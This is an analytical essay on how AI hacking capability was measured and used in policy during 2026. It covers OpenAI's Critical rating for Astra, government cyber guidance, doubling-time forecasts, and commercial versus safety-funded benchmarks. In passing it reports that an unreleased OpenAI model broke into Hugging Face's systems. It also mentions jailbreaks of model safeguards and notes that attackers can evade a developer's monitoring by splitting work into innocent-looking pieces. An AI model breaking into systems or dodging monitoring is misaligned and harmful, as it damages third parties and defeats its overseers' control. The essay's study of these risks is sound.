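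OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both Astra's test scores and an incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders can't tell whether the scores alone would have led OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also links the two events to OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework.

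OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after further tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features.

The release came only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had let some Astra training continue under the stricter rules. The threshold clearly led to significant limits on development, though not a complete halt. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, which cannot be determined from a hacking score.

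These decisions relied on tests of one model at one point in time. OpenAI needed to know whether Astra had reached a fixed level, and a good snapshot can help determine that. A trend is more useful before the decision, for estimating how much time is left to prepare.

### What government agencies cited

Government agencies also relied heavily on individual results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came closest to using a trend, in a post of 30 March 2026 that *Sovereign by necessity?* summarises. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model had completed the attack, and the models' activity was fairly easy to detect.

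The simulation was probably AISI's range The Last Ones, since £65 is close to the $85 that AISI gives for an attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. If so, the NCSC's figures can be used to test a simple forecast, which the NCSC didn't make itself. A sixfold increase in 18 months means the number of steps doubles about every seven months. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps, so at that rate the best models would average about 20 in April and 26 in July.

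The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and the leading American models in AISI's July comparison averaged 28.5. The forecast would have been about a tenth too low both times. It is much more accurate than the projection from AISI's time horizons for the same spring, partly because a range with 32 steps limits how large the error can be. But it would have missed the most important development, which was that a model completed the whole attack. Mythos Preview was the first to do so, and Anthropic announced it eight days after the NCSC's post.

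The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises on cyber security, updated its guidance on 30 April. ASD (2026) relied mainly on an assessment of Mythos Preview by AISI, a government evaluator. It also cited Mozilla's report that the model had found 271 vulnerabilities fixed in a single Firefox release, and unnamed researchers who had used cheap open models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's methods of finding bugs. Most of this evidence consisted of snapshots.

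ASD wrote that Mythos Preview was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual tasks, and that its main advance was linking them into a complete attack. AISI later found that the model was well above AISI's fitted trend even on individual tasks. A result that looks modest next to the previous model alone can therefore look different when compared with a longer series.

ASD also concluded that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would be many months behind the best models. Its evidence was about finding vulnerabilities, which is easier than exploiting them. In July, the open model Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the program in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Defenders may therefore have more time than ASD's warning suggests before open models can build the most serious attacks, though the lag in AISI's other tests was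 only four to seven months.

*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, repeats Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview can find unknown vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks, and adds that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. From this it predicts that such models will change the threats to organisations "considerably". The forecast relies on the developer's own demonstration, and nobody can check its accuracy because it gives neither a date nor a measurable outcome.

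In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that it expected AI to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. Satter (2026), in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, described the three-page statement as light on details. Most of the statement's advice was familiar, such as patching software quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online.

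Neither the Australian nor the New Zealand guidance mentions a doubling time or cites a real attack by AI, although Anthropic had disclosed such an attack in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

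ASD told organisations to patch promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet and prepare for break-ins, and it would presumably have given the same advice whether the time horizon doubled every five months or every eight. The pace of progress matters more for decisions about deadlines and budgets. In June, the US cyber defence agency CISA cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing threats from AI. To decide whether three days is short enough, CISA would need to know how quickly attackers can now turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, which AISI's time horizons don't measure.

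### One finding and a worldwide suspension

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The decision seems to have followed from a single finding. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

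Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Riegler and colleagues explain that the jailbreak was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

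The dispute was about a missing baseline. The finding showed that a jailbroken model could find certain flaws, but its importance depended on whether models already available to the public would find them too. Running a few of those models on the same code would have helped to answer that, and would not have required a doubling time. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that gives a jailbreak a score of zero if a public tool in an equivalent scaffold can produce the same result in a reasonable time.

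This episode shows the value of commercial snapshots as well as their risks. A government or AI developer may have to decide about a model within days, before anyone has enough results to update a trend curve. AI labs gave XBOW, a commercial tester, early access to several models, so it could assess them before or soon after release. The Mozilla bug count appeared in ASD's guidance within weeks of the announcement of Mythos Preview. Most readers can also understand a count of bugs in a familiar browser more easily than a change in an 80% time horizon.

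A fast result is less useful if there is nothing to compare it with. XBOW's posts usually include older models' scores on the same tasks, which makes them better suited to an urgent decision than a bug count or a single jailbreak. In this respect, a vendor with a fixed set of tasks can do much of what a government evaluator does.

### The objection to model-only rules

OpenAI's ratings and the American directive both apply to models, but a scaffold can greatly change what a model can do. Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting models is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A rule based on the model's own score would treat the very small model in their bug-finding experiment as harmless, even though their full system found every planted bug.

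Riegler and colleagues also found a gap in European law. The EU's AI Act places duties on model providers and on those who deploy AI systems, but it has no clear category for someone who builds a scaffold around another company's model. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Building a scaffold uses no training compute. The researchers think whoever builds and controls the whole system should have to assess what it can do, at least when others will rely on the result.

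OpenAI already makes some allowance for scaffolds. Its definition of Critical refers to a model with tools, and its range tests use a scaffold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's and the EU's laws on advanced AI, treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, because later scaffolds may get more out of the same model. This is a good reason to add a safety margin, but it doesn't establish how large the margin should be. Rerunning an old model in each year's best scaffold would provide some evidence.

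Restrictions on a model can also limit the scaffolds built on it. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, every request from an outside scaffold passes through the developer's monitoring, and the developer can block it. An attacker may get past the monitoring by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces, but using a scaffold isn't enough by itself. But once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor what they do with it or take it back.

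Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that their result can be used to argue against them, because their scaffold took months of expert work and an ordinary criminal without a strong model might have nothing useful. They reply that restrictions are meant to stop governments' hacking groups and organised crime, which can afford such experts, and that a published scaffold is easy to copy. Both the objection and the reply seem right, and they lead to different policies for different attackers. Restricting the best models may do a lot to stop amateurs but only delay a well-funded group.

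A second experiment in the same paper shows how a rule based on an AI judge's scores can mislead. The researchers had AI agents attack the safeguards of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 225 times each. The judge counted 61% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes. One of the researchers then read the answers behind those successes and found that 46% of all the attacks on GPT-4o had produced usable harmful instructions, while none of those on Claude Sonnet 4 had. A buyer who relied on the judge's scores and rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both.

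Only one person checked those answers, so the percentages are uncertain. However, three automated graders using a published scoring guide also rated GPT-4o as more harmful. The judge had often counted Claude Sonnet 4's carefully structured refusals as successes. More tests with the same judge would have made the percentage more precise but would not have corrected that mistake.

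## Would companies have produced the trend without safety-motivated evaluators?

Most of the evidence that governments cited in 2026 was snapshots, many of them from companies. The doubling times for hacking came from AISI and from researchers who used METR's method. This suggests that without evaluators motivated by AI safety, governments would have had no public, comparable series of AI hacking results when they needed one.

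Whether that is true depends partly on what "comparable" means. A series can be comparable from one model to the next on a single company's tasks, which is much easier to achieve than a unit that lets people compare results from different organisations.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order directing the US government to test the hacking abilities of leading models before release, with up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge, a charity that raises money for such work, argues that the agencies doing these tests need results they can compare across models and labs. The claim is harder to defend for June 2026 than for 2024, because companies had published a fair amount by then.

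Nobody can observe a world without AISI or METR, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of what each organisation did and the reasons it gave.

### Six features of a useful series

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced 40 professional-level CTF tasks that Peters, AISI and several AI labs have since used. The table compares the Cybench team, mostly at Stanford, with the other groups that have tested models repeatedly.

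| Group | Fixed tasks | Controlled scaffold | Stated effort | Human baseline | Regular publication | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | Yes, until it replaces them | Own platform, version not given | 80 actions | Five testers, on its public tasks only | With selected new models | None |
| Irregular | Yes, but private | Changed between models | In some reports | Experts' difficulty ratings | With many OpenAI models | None of its own |
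| OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly; both have moved to newer tests | Varies by test | Number of attempts, for some tests | Competition level, for OpenAI's CTF tasks | With major new models | OpenAI's High and Critical |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, public | Yes, with four compared | 15 turns and a token limit | Time of the first team to solve each task | One paper; others add scores | None |
| Lyptus Research | Yes, 291 tasks | Plan kept specialised agents separate | Two million tokens | Ten professionals | One study, after Peters' own | None |
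| AISI | Yes, a core of 70 | Yes, a plain one | 2.5 million tokens | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | Several updates | None tied to its doubling time |

No group has all six. XBOW and AISI look more alike than you would expect from their motives, since both keep a fixed set of tasks and limit effort. The clearest difference is that only the Cybench researchers, Lyptus Research and AISI give a human completion time for each task, which is needed to calculate a time horizon. None of these three sells a hacking product.

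### What a vendor gets paid for

A vendor's customers pay for a product that finds bugs, so a test is useful to the vendor as long as it helps improve that product. XBOW says in an FAQ that it has collected thousands of benchmark tasks, both to evaluate its system and to improve it. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the scores weaker evidence of ability on unfamiliar targets.

Vendors also change their tests for good reasons unrelated to preserving a trend. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* warns that some scores differ from those in an earlier announcement because the company has since added more software ecosystems and types of vulnerability. The wider test is probably better, but its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones unless depthfirst reruns the older models on it.

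Much of what vendors learn also stays private. XBOW was already comparing models when GPT-4 was the best available, and it has described testing many rivals after Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 took the lead in June 2024, so it must have a longer record than the few percentages in its posts. That record could be very useful to forecasters, but XBOW doesn't need to publish it to choose the best model for its product.

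Safety-motivated funders, by contrast, asked for trends explicitly. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks that people could use to "extrapolate whether and when" AI agents could cause large-scale destruction, among other things. It wanted scores that would rise gradually as models improved, and suggested partial credit and tasks ranging from short ones to ones that would take a human expert several hours. The programme paid out $25 million.

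Fifteen months later, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for a second programme still described capability evaluations as "closer to snapshots of current model performance than guides to future development". As a funder of new benchmarks, Open Philanthropy had some reason to find the existing ones inadequate. Its criticism also applied to tests by safety-motivated evaluators, who had not produced the trend either by early 2025. The request is good evidence that people who cared about AI risk wanted a trend and were willing to pay for one, but it doesn't show that only they could have produced it.

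Peters also built his series for policymakers, and he planned to seek feedback on the extended study at AI safety events. To better measure how long tasks take humans, Lyptus Research advertised for security professionals to join a study "replicating and extending METR's work" (*Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*). The advertisement appeared on an effective altruism site and listed forecasting among the relevant skills. It is hard to think of a customer who would have commissioned this study.

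### Why companies keep frozen tests anyway

A company that builds its product on other companies' models has to choose between them, and to choose well it has to test them on the same tasks. XBOW built its first set of tasks for this reason. Ziegler explains that the company packaged them like CTF challenges so that it could easily repeat the test and run it at scale.

This practice didn't depend on METR, which published its time-horizon method in 2025. It also produced more than a ranking. Ziegler compared how many actions successive OpenAI models needed and found that GPT-5.4 mainly got faster at finding vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 found more of them. A forecaster would want to know about this difference, which a single score for each model would not show.

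Like XBOW, Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, tests AI models. It gives every model the same challenges ten times, with a fresh copy of the target for each attempt. This design is more careful than that of Peters' first study, which had the resources for only one attempt per task. Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* reports that the company added four new models in January 2026.

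The security company Wiz tests several models in several scaffolds on 257 challenges. In its *Cyber Model Arena*, GPT-5.2 averaged 12.2% in OpenCode and 7.2% in Google's Gemini CLI. Analysts need comparisons like this to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* describes another vendor testing newer models a month after publishing its first results, because the experiments behind those results were already several months old.

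These examples are enough to reject the broadest version of the claim. Without any safety-motivated evaluators, some companies would very probably still have published repeated tests on fixed tasks by mid-2026. But each would have used its own scale, so readers couldn't have told whether models were improving at the same rate on different companies' tests.

Companies' failure to publish a doubling time is also limited evidence that they wouldn't have done so without safety-motivated evaluators. Once AISI and Peters had published theirs, a vendor had less to gain from producing another. If they hadn't, a company might have seen an opportunity for publicity, as XBOW did when it invited competitors to try its public benchmark.

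Peters himself used companies' repeated tests to describe progress since his first study. In late 2025, before he had new horizon estimates of his own, he pointed out that OpenAI's score on CVE-Bench, the benchmark of flaws in web applications, had risen from 40% with GPT-5 in August to 80% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company's figures were good enough to show rapid progress.

### The origin of Cybench

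Cybench is the best example of a public test that came from neither a vendor nor a safety organisation. All 40 tasks came from four existing security competitions, run by Hack The Box, Project Sekai, LosFuzzys and HKCERT. The challenges were written to test human hackers, and the organisers had released them with solutions and detailed records.

Those records provided a human baseline with little extra work. Zhang and colleagues measured each challenge's difficulty by the time the first team took to solve it. They also wrote a solution script for every task to check that the task still worked, and they divided the tasks into smaller steps so that a model could earn partial credit.

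They then ran eight models, allowing 15 turns per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best without the smaller steps as hints, solving 17.5% of the tasks. Between them, the models working without hints solved 73% of the tasks that had taken the first human team 11 minutes or less, and none that had taken longer. So in 2024 these researchers had already found the link between human time and difficulty for AI that time horizons depend on, but they had not fitted a curve to it or plotted it against release dates.

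The project had safety funding, though. Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding, and Open Philanthropy lists a $2.9 million grant to Stanford for a hacking benchmark under its work on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures dates the grant to July 2024 in *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*.

The Cybench paper came out in August 2024, so the researchers had probably done much of the work on the first version before the formal award. They may have known earlier that the money was coming, but a smaller Cybench could still have appeared without it. The same programme gave $2.1 million to New York University, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. A later programme gave $3.4 million to a group at Berkeley to build a test covering every stage of an attack, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*.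 Together with the Cybench grant, these come to about $8.4 million, so university benchmarks don't clearly show what would have happened without safety funding.

Zhang and colleagues had mixed motives. They hoped to give policymakers better information about the risks, but also to explore the use of AI for penetration testing. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* traces the project to a law student, Andy Zhang, who wanted to know how well AI performs in real conditions, and to a Stanford lab that applies data science to law and policy.

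Two other academic benchmarks from the same period, InterCode-CTF and the NYU CTF Dataset, roughly indicate what would have happened without safety-motivated evaluators. Both also took their tasks from security competitions, but they graded difficulty by the points that organisers had assigned before anyone attempted the challenges. Academics would therefore probably have supplied fixed public tasks anyway. It is less certain that they would have supplied tasks with measured human times, although the competitions had already collected some of that data.

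The commercial firm Irregular later plotted the Cybench scores of leading models, showing a rise from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The chart is imperfect because some scores cover only a subset of the tasks and others include a correction for contamination. It is also hard to credit to either companies or safety-motivated evaluators alone, because Irregular published it, AI labs supplied many of the scores, a safety funder helped to pay for the benchmark, and competition organisers wrote the tasks.

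### Irregular's customers and Anthropic's two roles

Irregular is an ordinary company, judged by its income. AI labs and the British government pay for its work, and the investment firm Sequoia led its funding rounds, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, called the work "a new market". Google DeepMind has also hired the firm, according to Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*.

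Irregular's customers buy these tests largely to assess risk. OpenAI cites them in its safety documents, and Anthropic used Irregular's SOLVE framework, which rates the difficulty of hacking tasks, to assess Claude 4, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Reflection included Irregular's results in the safety chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report*, along with results from other outside firms.

Safety policies helped create the demand for these tests. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed commitments on the safety of their most advanced models, and a developer whose policy includes capability thresholds needs someone to test its models. Without such policies, companies would still have wanted some testing, to learn whether criminals could use their products to break into places like hospitals before it happened. But the demand would probably have been smaller, and developers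 would have had less reason to publish the results.

Irregular may also have received safety funding before its venture capital became public. Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs — Technological Risk Mitigation* records a two-year, $6.8 million grant awarded in February 2024. Pattern Labs was Irregular's name at the time, so the recipient is almost certainly the same firm. The grant was for software and analysis to reduce the security risks of new technologies, and its description doesn't mention tests of AI hacking. It may have helped sustain the young firm, but it can't be credited with Irregular's test suites.

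The answer depends a lot on how one classifies Irregular. If it counts as a purely commercial evaluator, then by the end of 2025 a company had published an 18-month curve on fixed private tasks, which seriously weakens the claim. If its tests exist because of safety policies, the best remaining commercial evidence is XBOW's series, which has a break in the middle. The second reading seems closer to the truth, because the safety policies explain both why the labs paid for the tests and why some of the results became public.

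Anthropic is even harder to classify. It sells access to Claude, and its hacking results attract attention to its models. Anthropic writes that its Frontier Red Team also tries to "anticipate what comes next" and to provide evidence for decision-makers in national security and policy. Measuring a trend has a similar purpose. Anthropic also invited XBOW to help assess Mythos Preview, and about two months passed before XBOW could publish its findings. Those results came from a vendor's test, but a lab with a safety mission had asked for them.

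Without safety-motivated evaluators, companies would still have had commercial reasons to test AI hacking, though Anthropic's red team, and perhaps Anthropic itself, would presumably not have existed. A developer that wanted to sell security tools would have needed to know whether its new model was better at finding bugs than its last one, as Microsoft did when it tested its system on old Windows flaws.

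### Method, repetition and thresholds

The method is the strongest argument that the safety-motivated evaluators made a difference. Exam designers already had the statistics, and competition organisers had recorded solving times for years, but METR combined the two in a way that a non-specialist could understand.

Applying the method to hacking was not especially difficult once METR had published it. Peters did so within months, at his own expense, and a security company could have done the same. Without METR and Peters, the trend would therefore probably have appeared later, though how much later is unknown. Peters produced his first estimate in June 2025, a year before the American order on testing. If companies had taken more than a year longer to produce something similar, governments would have had no doubling time for hacking when the order came.

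Companies did much better at funding repeated tests. XBOW and Irregular kept testing new models because the results were useful to them or their customers, and this commercial funding may be more durable than a grant. Lyptus Research ran out of funds after one large study, but others can continue its work because it published a dataset of its task horizons. XBOW's and Irregular's newer tasks remain private.

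Companies didn't pay to time people on each task, though they had the means. XBOW could have built a basic human baseline in 2024 by recording how long its five testers spent on each challenge. Instead, it reported how many challenges each tester solved, because that was enough to show that its product could match a senior professional. AISI and Lyptus Research collected times for individual tasks because they wanted to compare models over several years.

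OpenAI has published most of the results measured against a threshold. It is a company, but it publishes these ratings because of a safety policy and, more recently, laws on advanced AI. XBOW's customers want to know which of their own systems an attacker could break into, and they gain little from learning that the model behind the test has passed a threshold linked to thousands of deaths.

In its second programme, Open Philanthropy asked for hacking tests whose scores corresponded to the abilities of particular kinds of attacker, so that a result might show whether a model could do the work of a criminal gang or a state's hacking unit. A policymaker could use such a scale to decide when to act. It would be expensive to build, since somebody would have to establish what those attackers can do, and a vendor could sell penetration tests without it.
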